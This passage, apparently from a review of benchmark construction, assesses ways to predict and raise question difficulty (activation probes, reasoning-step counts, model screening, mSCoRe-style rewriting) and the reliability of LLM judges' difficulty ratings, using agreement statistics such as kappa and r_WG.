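Probes did well on AMC even with tiny models. One on a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.84, although a model that small would struggle to solve many competition problems. This suggests that the probe relies largely on visible features of a problem, such as its topic and phrasing, and that a model's activations can show that a problem is hard for people even when it isn't hard for the model.

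In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared asking with probing as ways to predict which questions a model would find hard. They tested both on the same questions, including some from CommonsenseQA, and counted a question as hard for a model if it failed to answer correctly three times out of three.

| Method, on CommonsenseQA | AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL 7B | AUROC for InternVL3 8B |
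|---|---|---|
| Asking the model itself | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Asking another model | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Checking whether repeated answers agree | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Small network trained on the activations | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Qwen rated nearly every question easy, whether or not it could answer it. But its activations, recorded before it began its answer, distinguished fairly well between the questions it could answer and those it couldn't.

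These results are compatible with the poor ratings because a probe is trained on hundreds of questions with known results, while a prompted judge isn't shown which earlier questions turned out to be hard. The probe also uses thousands of activation values, and training on the labels determines how to weight them. Labels couldn't improve a single rating in this way, because stretching or shifting its scale wouldn't change how it ranks the questions. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when a trained combination of many separate ratings beat a single difficulty score.

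Benchmark builders can use this only if they have a model whose activations are accessible, which excludes most commercial ones, and labels for the group they care about. A probe trained to predict one model's mistakes doesn't necessarily work for another. When Zhu and colleagues trained their method on Qwen and tested it on Llama, it did no better than chance. Changing the questions hurt performance less. After training on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no reasoning questions, the method still scored 0.66 on CommonsenseQA.

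Difficulty labels from models may also go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small model further on mathematics and fitted new probes as it improved. The AMC probes, which predict human difficulty, stayed about as accurate or got better, while the GSM8K probes, which predict difficulty for models, lost up to half their accuracy in some parts of the model. They tested only one model, so this is only weak evidence that human difficulty is the more stable target.

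### Counting reasoning steps

Many difficulty rubrics, including the one in mSCoRe, rely on the number of steps a question takes, which is only a proxy for difficulty. Suppose a question needs n steps, and someone gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. Four steps at 95% each give an 81% chance, so a question with a single step that requires a little-known fact, at 40%, is much harder. Difficulty depends on both the number of steps and how hard each one is, and the second varies between people, weak models and strong models. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right still has a 99% chance of getting ten steps right.

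The results from KLEAR are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues rewrote existing questions so that they needed the same knowledge but applied it in a more complicated way. At one level, the solver has to judge whether a single rule fits the case, and at the next, two or more rules compete. On the 30 original questions that had versions at both levels, A.X K1, a Korean model, fell from 52% at the first level to 22% at the second, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93% to 82%, and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 93%. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but the extra reasoning clearly lowered some models' scores far more than others'.

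*Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for commonsense questions. One CommonsenseQA example asks where all animals live, with the options the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. The solver has to notice that most of the options suit only some animals, though the question looks like plain recall. Lian and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question several times, picked the correct reasoning chain that used the fewest pieces of knowledge, and counted the pieces that weren't already in the question.

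They sorted the questions by this count and had models answer them without first reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, Llama correctly answered 84.1% of the third with the lowest counts and 59.3% of the third with the highest counts, a gap of 24.8 points. Gemma 2 9B, which was not used for the counting, had a gap of 19.6 points. On three other benchmarks, the gaps for the two models ranged from 7 to 21 points.

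So the count contains information about difficulty, and it isn't just a quirk of one model. It comes from successful attempts at an answer rather than a rating made by reading the question, so it partly resembles outcome-based screening. If Llama rarely answers a question correctly, there are fewer correct chains to choose from, and the shortest of a few tends to be longer than the shortest of many. This alone could explain part of the gap for Llama. The gap also halved, to 12.7 points, after Llama had trained on the benchmark, so questions with a high count can become easier.

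A judge can also estimate the number of reasoning steps directly. Sychev and colleagues asked theirs whether each MMLU-Pro question needed few, a medium number or many steps, and separately whether it needed complex reasoning. The answers look sensible by subject. The judge rated about 90% of engineering questions as needing complex reasoning, compared with 50% in philosophy, and almost no psychology questions as needing many steps. But Sychev and colleagues consider the step estimates less reliable than the yes/no answers, and plausible averages by subject don't show that a judge can rank two questions about the same everyday topic.

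Model judges seem to rate a question's demands better when they have a worked solution. In KLEAR, GPT-5.4 rated how much application each of 60 questions demanded, on a scale from 0 to 3. When it saw only the question and answer, its agreement with human annotators was 0.47, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more. When it also had a model-written explanation of the answer, agreement rose to 0.69, higher than the 0.60 between annotators. Benchmark builders who want step counts would probably get better ones by having a model write out a solution before the judge rates the question. Even then, the count describes that solution, and builders would need to compare it with actual results on the questions before treating it as a measure of difficulty.

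### Running models on the questions

Screening questions by whether models answer them correctly avoids having to predict difficulty, at least for the models tested. Kim and colleagues had an automated judge check each newly written question against eleven criteria, such as whether it stayed within the intended knowledge and whether a shortcut gave the answer away. They write that this rubric "does not measure difficulty", and a question can meet all eleven criteria and still be easy. They therefore also had a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, try each question, and treated any that it got right as too easy.

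Of 1,964 candidate questions, 627 met every criterion in the rubric, but GPT-5-nano got only 294 (47%) of those wrong. It got 35% of the other candidates wrong. The model was slightly more likely to miss questions that passed the rubric, perhaps because some of the criteria remove shortcuts, but a builder who relied on the rubric alone would have accepted more easy questions than hard ones. Kim and colleagues sent candidates back for one revision if they failed the rubric or GPT-5-nano answered them correctly, which brought the number passing both checks to 623 before human review.

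One attempt by one model is a crude test of difficulty. The questions have four or five options, so GPT-5-nano would get about a fifth to a quarter of them right by guessing, and the filter would treat those as too easy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the questions they kept may also reflect weaknesses specific to GPT-5-nano, and they suggest using repeated attempts and several screening models. GPT-5-nano is also a weak model, so the questions it gets wrong aren't necessarily hard for the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 92%.

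In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) used four stronger models to filter questions for a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. They generated 2,200 candidates and kept the 1,013 that at most two of the models got right. Two researchers then reviewed these by hand and kept 354, including 22% of the questions that no model had solved and 40% of those that two had solved. The researchers were also balancing the types of question, but the pattern suggests that faulty questions were more common among those that seemed hardest.

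The difficulty carried over to models that had taken no part in the screening, as the last column shows.

| Screening models that got the question right | Candidates kept for review | In the final benchmark | Accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 4 | 147 | 33 | 29% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 41% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 59% |

On questions that all four screening models failed, the other models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. This is much stronger evidence that a method can order questions by difficulty for new models than any of the rating studies provides.

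The screening was noisy, though. During screening, the four models gave a total of 565 correct answers on the 354 final questions. In the later evaluation, just three of them (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large) gave about 645 on the same questions. Different settings could explain some of the increase, but chance is an obvious cause too. A filter that keeps questions because models got them wrong once will also keep some that the models missed by bad luck, so the finished benchmark will look easier than it did during screening.

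ARCH-B also shows that screening questions with models may reveal little about how hard people find them. Non-experts recruited online got 35% of the questions right, compared with 84% for the best model. Across the eleven question types, the rank correlation between human accuracy and average model accuracy was 0.33, but with so few types the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Participants received the same pay however well they did, so a lack of effort may explain some of their errors.

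### Scores that mix several things

In *XDomainBench*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 8,598 multi-turn conversations about science and gave every turn a difficulty score between 0 and 1. The score combines the performance of three pilot models with measures of text complexity. They use it to label conversations by how difficulty changes, such as a gradual increase or a sudden spike.

The score is convenient for describing how a conversation develops, but, as is usual with mixed scales, a turn in simple language that all three pilot models fail can score the same as a dense, technical one that they handle easily. Showing that models do worse on high-scoring turns would also be partly circular, because poor model performance itself raises the score.

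Using ratings first and model results second makes more sense than blending them. A cheap judge could rate the whole pool, and the builder could then run expensive models only on the questions with high ratings. How much this saves depends on how accurate the ratings are. With a correlation of 0.44 and the same bell-curve assumption, keeping only the top-rated fifth would discard about 59% of the truly hardest fifth before any other model had tried them. Discarding only the lower-rated half would keep about three quarters of the hardest fifth and halve the cost of the model runs.

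## Can a model tell whether a question can be made harder?

A judge that gives a seed question an expandability score of 3 predicts that rewriting it will produce a harder question that still works. A builder can test this prediction by doing the rewrite.

The judge gave the invented umbrella question a 3 because a rewriter could add details such as a carpeted hall and a toddler. It was right that there was room for more detail but wrong about the effect, because these details change the answer. With a toddler around, a stand on a carpet is a poor place for a wet umbrella, and the bathtub, which the answer key marks as wrong, is probably the best one.

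Expansion yield measures the result directly, as the share of attempted variants that are valid, have a correct answer key, and lower the accuracy of a stated group of models or people compared with the seed question. For example, if a model writes ten variants of a seed, and two are too garbled to answer, one has the wrong key, four are sound but no harder, and three are sound and harder, the yield is 30%. A builder who looked only at accuracy might count six successes, because the three broken variants also lower accuracy.

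The mSCoRe expandability rubric covers how much room a question has for new elements, but not whether its answer would still be correct after they were added.

### How mSCoRe rewrites a question

Researchers have used language models to repeatedly rewrite prompts into harder ones since at least 2023, with Evol-Instruct, a method for producing training data for the WizardLM models. Ngo and colleagues adapted the idea to multiple-choice questions.

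Before the first rewrite, a model writes a paragraph of background for the seed, called the commonsense context, and a chain of reasoning steps that eliminates the wrong options. Following a single rewriting prompt, the model then adds detail to the context and reworks the question to use it. It also adjusts the existing options to fit, keeping the correct one close to its original meaning, and adds a plausible wrong option, along with a reasoning step that eliminates it.

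A separate prompt then has the model merge the context into the question, so that the test taker sees a short question and has to supply the background. Repeating the procedure produces the next level. Seed questions have five options and each level adds one, so a level 3 question has eight.

For example, the level 1 rewrite of the live performance question, whose keyed answer is "go to theatre", asks how to immerse yourself fully in the atmosphere of a live performance and adds listening to a podcast about the performance as an option. But it also changes "watch play", which was arguably as good as the keyed answer, to "watch a recording at home". This change removes a flaw and probably makes the question easier.

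The added reasoning step does little in this example. At level 1, the reference reasoning uses a third step to eliminate the podcast. That step is unnecessary, because the first step at level 2 eliminates both the podcast and the recording on the grounds that neither puts you in the theatre.

A social question about German schools asks which experience would suit a diverse family visiting Germany, and the keyed answer is compulsory school swimming lessons. The CultureBank entry behind it describes a two-year course, which a visiting family could hardly join, so the key was doubtful before any rewriting. The first two rewrites made the question mention benefits and lengthened the keyed option to match them. By level 3 that option repeats the phrase "cultural exchange" from the question and has 20 words, while no wrong option has more than 12. A test-taker could therefore choose it without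 knowing anything about Germany.

Two examples can't show how common these faults are. A human check of the variants could have, but Ngo and colleagues don't report one.

### What happened to accuracy

Ngo and colleagues tested eight models, nearly all from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. The researchers went beyond level 3 only for the English and social questions.

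| Model and questions | Level 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general, five languages | 79.2 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general, five languages | 78.9 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 70.4 | | | |
| GPT-4o, general, English | 80.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general, English | 78.5 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
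| GPT-4o, social | 73.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 66.0 |

Most of the fall comes early. GPT-4o lost 9.7 points on the general questions between levels 0 and 3, 6.1 of them by level 2. In English, it lost 10.5 points at the first rewrite and only 2 more over the next five. Most other models' scores also levelled off, though those of Aya 32B, a multilingual model, kept falling. Ngo and colleagues suggest that adding context and reasoning steps may have little further effect after a certain point, perhaps because of the multiple-choice format.

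The procedure's effect varied widely by language. Between levels 0 and 3, GPT-4o lost 15 points in Chinese and 14.5 in French, but only 2.5 in Japanese. Llama 3.3 70B lost 13, 14.5 and 4 points respectively. Since two models from different companies show the same pattern, the questions are probably the cause. Either the rewriter added more difficulty in Chinese and French, or it made more mistakes in those languages.

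The test prompt also mattered. OpenAI's o1 lost 8 points on the social questions when the prompt listed the reasoning skills that Ngo and colleagues had defined, and 23 points when the prompt was only an instruction to reason step by step. Whether a variant counts as harder therefore depends on how the builder runs the test, so builders should report the prompt as well as the models with any figure for yield.

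GPT-4o also generated the data, which Ngo and colleagues acknowledge may have helped its scores, but they note that Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well on the general questions. Llama's score also fell slightly less between levels 0 and 3 (by 8.5 points), so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have had an advantage on the variants it wrote.

### What the fall could mean

Part of the fall is just arithmetic, because extra options make guessing less successful. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With m options, its accuracy is

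k + (1 − k)/m.

If GPT-4o knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its score of 79.2% with five options implies that k is 74%. With eight options and the same k, it would score 74% + 26%/8, or about 77.3%. The lower chance of guessing correctly therefore explains about 2 points of the 9.7-point drop. In Japanese, it explains about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point drop, so the rewriting there may have added almost no difficulty.

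Real models rule out some options and choose among the others instead of guessing at random. Adding a silly option would therefore not lower their accuracy, but a tempting one could lower it by more than the formula predicts.

The other 7.7 points could come from real difficulty or from errors in the questions. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong, so wrong keys on 10% of the level 3 questions would account for all 7.7 points. If the faulty questions instead had two defensible answers, and the model chose the keyed one half the time, 20% of the questions would have to be faulty. Errors also accumulate because each level builds on the one before, so an error rate of roughly 3% to 7% per rewrite would be enough.

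The flattening in English suggests that the later rewrites added few errors and little difficulty. They may have added little difficulty because the new details can point to the answer. For example, the level 2 version of the live performance question is longer, but it mentions lasting memories and a sense of community, which give the reader two more reasons to choose the theatre.

The number of reasoning steps is also ambiguous. The reference reasoning gets longer at each level, while o1 uses about three steps at every level. Ngo and colleagues interpret this as o1 failing to adapt to harder questions. It could also mean that many of the added steps are unnecessary, like the one that eliminates the podcast.

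A few comparisons would have helped separate these explanations. People could have answered both the seeds and the variants, and the rewriter could have reworded some seeds without trying to make them harder. Most importantly for the filter, some seeds with low expandability scores could have gone through the same procedure. Without that comparison, even a fall due entirely to real difficulty would not show whether the judge had picked the right seeds, because rejected seeds might have yielded variants that were just as hard.

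### How often are rewritten questions valid?

Other studies have checked model-written variants and found errors often enough to matter here. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to imitate two human-written reading tests, DROP (counting and arithmetic) and CondaQA (negation). After several rounds of improvements to the prompts, one author judged the results. When the model only paraphrased a passage, 96.5% of its edits were valid. When it added a reasoning step to a question, which is closest to what mSCoRe requires, 65% were. The same prompt had reached 81% on the 16 examples used to develop it, so checking only a few variants can be misleading.

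Acceptance rates also depended on the reviewer. In a smaller sample of the edits that add a reasoning step, language researchers accepted 78% and the author accepted 53%.

Questions become less valid when a model is repeatedly asked to make them harder. To produce training data rather than a benchmark, *CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from mathematics and programming problems and asked a model up to eight times to make each one harder. The process stopped when other models judged the latest version unsolvable or easier than the previous one. For most of the models that wrote the questions, difficulty rose over the rounds while the share of solvable questions fell, and the smaller models did worst.

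One seed question asks how many ways there are to select numbers from a list so that the total is odd. The first rewrite adds two more conditions. The third rewrite has six conditions in all, and only about one selection in 18,480 meets all of them, so for short lists the answer is usually zero. The question looks much more complicated, but someone could often answer it correctly by guessing zero.

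Peng and colleagues sorted about 39,000 failed attempts to make questions harder by cause. About two thirds produced unsolvable questions, most often because information was missing or the conditions contradicted each other. The other third, 12,916 questions, had become easier instead. Peng and colleagues don't report the total number of attempts, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

Experts then checked a sample of 200 questions and found that 82% of the accepted ones were valid. They also found valid questions among the rejected ones. The checking model had labelled these unsolvable because they were too hard for it, so an automatic check can discard some of the best variants.

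*GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) relied on people instead. The benchmark tests reasoning with school-level knowledge and has 365 seed questions, most of them logic puzzles. A model wrote ten candidate variants of each, and human experts discarded the incorrect or illogical ones. If fewer than three were left, people wrote the missing ones by hand. The finished benchmark has 1,095 variants, three per seed.

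That is 30% of the candidates, but it isn't a yield, because three was the target and some seeds probably had more than three good variants. The number of candidates out of ten that survived for each seed would be more useful. Liu and colleagues must have known these counts when they decided where to step in. If they published them with the seeds, others could use them directly to test an expandability judge.

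### Are the valid ones harder?

A valid variant can still be too easy. Gill and colleagues compared models on the human-written tests and on GPT-4 Turbo's versions, after removing invalid and ambiguous questions from GPT-4 Turbo's versions. On DROP, every model scored higher on the model-written version, with GPT-4o rising from 62.8 to 83.9 out of 100. On CondaQA, the ranking also changed, and o3-mini moved from sixth of seven models to first. The researchers who reviewed the material often preferred the model-written questions and edits, so people may not notice the loss of difficulty when they read the questions.

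In that study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote to the original guidelines and wasn't asked to improve on the human questions. But direct requests for harder questions often fail too. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring expansion yield. It used 200 cases each from tests about company finances, medical research and contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to make each input harder while keeping the correct answer the same, and other model calls checked that the evidence for the answer remained and that the case was realistic. A single rewrite passed these checks and lowered accuracy for about 13% of the cases. A search that tried 44 variants of each case, building on the best so far, succeeded for 52.4%.

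These two figures also suggest that questions differ in expandability. If every attempt had a 13% chance of success, at least one of 44 attempts would succeed in more than 99% of cases. The search failed for nearly half, so some cases must be much harder to expand than others. The comparison is rough because the search and the single rewrite used different prompts, but it implies that there are real differences for an expandability score to predict.

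The 52.4% may be too high because it includes any drop in accuracy over ten responses, and a search with 44 tries has many chances to find a drop by chance alone. The validity checks are also uncertain. People accepted 39 of the 40 rewrites they reviewed, including 19 of the 20 that the automatic check had rejected. Either the check was too strict or the people weren't looking closely enough, and Kumaran and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

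Software can test whether the answer to a rewritten programming problem is still right, which it can't do for commonsense questions. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had a model disguise classic problems, such as colouring the points of a network, until four other models failed to solve them. Every rewrite had to agree with a reference program, and a model outside that group had to be able to solve it. People judged only 4.2% of a sample of 480 rewrites unfaithful to the original, and the disguises lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 points.

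Their procedure also includes something like an expandability judgment. When a model still solves a question after a rewrite, a checker identifies the shortcut the model used and decides whether new wording could block it or whether the shortcut is the task itself. The second verdict is similar to a rating of 1 on the mSCoRe expandability scale. But the checker decides after seeing how models solved the problem, while the mSCoRe judge saw only the seed question.

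### Harder by which rewrite?

The best evidence that rewriting can make commonsense questions harder without breaking them comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*. They took 1,600 English and Chinese questions from HellaSwag and a Chinese counterpart, and had a model write seven kinds of variant. People checked the 24,260 variants it produced and kept 11,200, one of each kind per question.

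People answered 96.0% of the originals and 96.9% of the variants correctly, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.1%. If many variants had been faulty, people should have done worse too. This human comparison, which mSCoRe lacks, shows that models' accuracy can fall without faulty questions being the cause, and that variants may be harder only for models.

Rewording the question hardly affected the models, but adding a "not", or changing the story so that a different ending fits, accounted for more than half of the fall in accuracy for almost every model. On the negated questions, average accuracy was only 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must have been choosing the endings that would fit without the "not". Many of these were small models answering without reasoning, and current models may well do better.

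The effect of a rewrite also depends on the model. *EvolMathEval* (2025) tested several ways of making mathematics problems harder, including changing the formulas, changing the wording, and joining problems together. With all of them applied, DeepSeek-V3 got 27% right and Doubao-Seed-1.6 got 74%. Without the joining, DeepSeek's accuracy rose to 74%, while Doubao's rose only to 85%. A second full round of rewriting lowered accuracy by a further 5 points for DeepSeek and 2 for Doubao, which resembles the flattening in mSCoRe.

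A question's expandability therefore depends on how it will be rewritten. The HellaSwag questions should score low if the plan is to reword them and high if the plan is to negate them. The mSCoRe rubric covers added complexity in general and doesn't describe the rewrite that will follow.

A more useful rubric could ask whether a writer can add one fact and one tempting wrong option, such that the fact rules out the new option and the old answer stays correct. The judge could also draft the variant before giving a score. For the umbrella question, it would then have to write the sentence about the toddler, which would give it a better chance of detecting any effect on the answer. These suggestions are untested.

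### An experiment to test the scores

None of these studies compares expandability scores with the results of rewriting. Only Ngo and colleagues rated seeds for expandability beforehand, and they didn't publish the scores. No other published study seems to make the comparison either, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

A benchmark builder would rate an unfiltered pool of questions and draw 100 seed questions at random from each of the three expandability levels. A model that isn't given the ratings would then write five harder variants of each seed, using one fixed prompt. Each variant would replace a wrong option instead of adding one, so the odds of guessing correctly stay the same. The model would also reword each seed once without trying to make it harder.

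Three people would answer each variant without seeing the answer key, and say whether the question was clear and whether a second option was defensible. Several models, excluding the one that wrote the variants, would answer the seeds and variants repeatedly, because a variant as hard as its seed will look harder nearly half the time by chance. The reworded seeds would show how large a drop in accuracy has to be to suggest that a variant is harder.

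The builder could then compare the yields at the three levels. With 500 variants per level, yields of 20% for low-scoring seeds and 35% for high-scoring ones would differ by more than three standard errors, even if variants of the same seed tend to succeed or fail together (with a correlation of 0.3, say). Gill and colleagues paid about $1.40 per answer for similar work, so the human answers would cost around $6,300.

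The scores should also outperform simpler predictors, such as a seed's length or rated difficulty. Another option is trial and error. *BONSAI* (2026), which is about improving written instructions for AI agents, defines a text's "evolvability" as the expected score of its rewrites and estimates it by averaging the scores of the rewrites made so far. A builder could similarly try two variants of each seed, then use the rest of the budget on the seeds where those worked. Using the judge takes much less work per seed because nobody has to check variants, but that only helps if its scores predict which seeds would have passed.

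## How repeatable are the scores, and what distorts them?

A benchmark builder can check scores by rerunning the same judge, comparing different judges, or comparing a judge with people, and these checks can give very different results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same model answers three times and gave 94% of them the same score every time. Its intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect consistency, was 0.977. Two different judges agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These figures don't measure how well either judge agrees with people.

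Other judges' scores are less repeatable, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven judges twice on five datasets and got the same score both times for 64% to 98% of items. At temperature 0.7, which adds randomness, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score for that item. Consistency also depends on the criterion. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), two judges scored the coherence of summaries consistently but not their fluency. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found differences between criteria, and found that more detailed prompts made the scores more consistent.

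These studies all scored answers. The nearest equivalent for questions is the shuffling test by Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's ratings of everyday knowledge were much less stable than its ratings of other demands.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of questions that two raters put on the same level. It can mislead when most questions belong on one level, as they may for commonsense-ness in a pool of everyday questions. If two raters each call 90% of questions "high" and agree on 85%, their agreement is only slightly better than chance, because independent ratings with those proportions would agree on at least 81% on average.

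| | Second rater: high | Second rater: low |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: high | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| First rater: low | 7.5% | 2.5% |

If they had handed out the same labels at random, both would have said "high" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and "low" for 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which the raters actually agree, and p_e is the share on which random labelling would make them agree. Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17. The low score makes sense, because the second rater confirms only a quarter of the questions that the first calls "low". If the filter's job is to find those questions, 85% is a very flattering figure.

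The difference is large in practice too. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices between two answers 84.9% of the time on one dataset, but kappa was only 0.51. Part of the gap is because the 84.9% excludes pairs that people called a tie.

Weighted kappa suits ordered ratings better than plain kappa, which counts all disagreements equally. It usually weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2.

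Another measure, within-group agreement, compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

r_WG = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1)/12),

where s² is the variance of the ratings a question received and A is the number of levels. The denominator is the variance if raters chose every level equally often. An r_WG of 1 means that the ratings are identical, and 0 means that they are as scattered as random ones.

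Unlike kappa, r_WG ignores how often the raters use each level. The two raters in the table have a variance of 0.5 on the 15% of questions where they disagree and 0 on the rest, so their average variance is 0.075. With two levels, the denominator is 0.25, which gives an r_WG of 0.70. This meets the usual threshold for good agreement, although the same ratings have a kappa of only 0.17.

### The DeLeAn agreement study

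This weakness affects some of the best evidence that a model can rate questions as people do. Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 questions for each of the 18 DeLeAn scales, with at least three at every level. Five co-authors shared the resulting 900 rating tasks, with three of them doing each task independently. They then held a consensus meeting, which the paper describes as a Delphi procedure. If the three ratings differed by two or more levels, the group discussed the question until it agreed. Otherwise the majority rating stood.

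Before the meeting, agreement among the human raters (r_WG) averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for the social sciences and humanities to 0.91 for three other scales. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression. The paper describes the GPT-4o figures as Spearman correlations in one passage, but as r_WG in the methods section and the results table.

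With six levels (0 to 5+), the denominator is 35/12, or about 2.92. An r_WG of 0.86 therefore allows a variance of 0.14 × 2.92 ≈ 0.41, or a standard deviation of about 0.64 levels. That is more error than a reader might expect from a score of 0.86. Each question has only two ratings, GPT-4o's and the consensus, so the average would be the same if GPT-4o were one level off on 82% of the questions and exactly right on the rest. GPT-4o may well have done better, with more exact matches and a few larger misses, but we can't tell from the average. A builder who rejects every question below a certain level would want to know how often the judge is one level off.

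The figures of 0.86 and 0.83 are also not evidence that GPT-4o agrees with people better than they agree with each other, because the consensus had already removed some individual slips. The group attributed these slips to misread words, gaps in knowledge, cultural differences and perhaps tiredness. The raters also probably knew the rubrics better than outsiders would. Still, this study checked ratings of questions, so it is more relevant to filtering than most larger studies of graded answers.

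### Unstable verdicts

Some benchmark builders test their grading criteria and discard the unstable ones. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, wrote 12,920 yes/no criteria for grading replies to 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. They had GPT-4.1 grade one model's replies three times at temperature 0 and dropped every criterion whose verdict changed. They also dropped criteria that every model passed, that every model failed, or that the weakest model passed and the two strongest failed. Together, the filters removed 34.9% of the criteria.

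Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, used a stricter test. Three judges applied 14,450 criteria to financial reports, with ten reports for each user query. A criterion was kept only if the judges agreed on all ten reports, and only 25.52% passed. That figure overstates the disagreement, because each criterion had ten chances to fail. In a separate sample, the judges were unanimous on 85% of individual verdicts. At that rate, if verdicts were independent, all ten would be unanimous only 19% of the time. A single judge was fairly stable by comparison, with 9% of its verdicts changing over three runs.

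Both studies grade answers, so they are only indirect evidence about rating questions. Malaquias Junior and colleagues also used two models to rate the chats' difficulty on a five-level scale, but they applied their stability filter to the grading criteria, not to those ratings.

Benchmark builders can easily run the same repeat test on their own rubric. A criterion that gets unstable scores is probably badly written, but builders shouldn't automatically discard every question with an unstable score. A question that alternates between 2 and 3 may lie on the boundary, and discarding all such questions would bias the benchmark towards clear-cut cases.

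### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Models learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with ordered levels. On essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. On ratings of chatbot replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31.

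The LLM judges' errors also overlapped with those of one decision model, Jev. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

Noisy human labels explain some of this. On four of the six datasets with several human raters, the judges matched the label at least as well as a single person matched the other raters. But noise doesn't explain the essay results, since agreement between human raters there was 0.50.

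A benchmark builder who asks only models for ratings can also miss real disagreement between people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes three Thai bar exam answers that divided the human examiners. On these, 22 models of many sizes and from many companies scored like two of the examiners. Only one small model leaned towards the remaining examiner, and it did so inconsistently. However, three answers is a tiny sample.

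Luan and colleagues found agreement between models more informative. In their validation sample, the model judges were unanimous on 3,436 verdicts, and the three human experts unanimously chose the opposite verdict on only 38 of them. The average kappa was 0.69 between models and experts and 0.62 among the experts. Yes/no checks on a report are probably easier to get right than broad ratings. Rated difficulty seems closer to the essay case, since the models' ratings of exam questions matched one another better than they matched students' results.

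### Scores that bunch together

If a judge gives nearly every question the same score, the scores do little to help a benchmark builder choose between them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that scores for answers cluster near the top of the scale, and suggests that most answers look good when a judge rates them one at a time. On a five-level scale, Llama 70B gave the better of two answers a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites other studies in which scores clustered around the middle.

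How language-model judges distort scores depends on the material. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 judges on Portuguese and English essays and compared their scores for weak and strong essays with people's. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges used too narrow a range, scoring weak essays higher than people did and strong ones lower. A third set showed no such effect, and the fourth showed the reverse.

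The first remedy is to look at the distribution of scores before choosing a cutoff. Showing the judge a few reference questions may also help. Another option is to sample several ratings at a temperature above 0 and average them. A question rated 2 seven times and 3 three times would then score 2.3. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that a higher temperature raised one small model's correlation with human ratings of stories from 0.22 to 0.31, because averaging recovered distinctions hidden by a single whole-number rating. The higher temperature made little difference for the other five models.

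### One criterion leaking into another

When one prompt asks for several scores, a general impression can affect all of them. Psychologists call this a halo effect. A language model also generates each score from text that includes the earlier ones.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation remaining between an essay's sub-scores after accounting for its overall quality and the judge's severity. Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced this correlation for five of six cheap judges, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It is unclear whether models have more halo than trained people, because the answer reversed when Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays.

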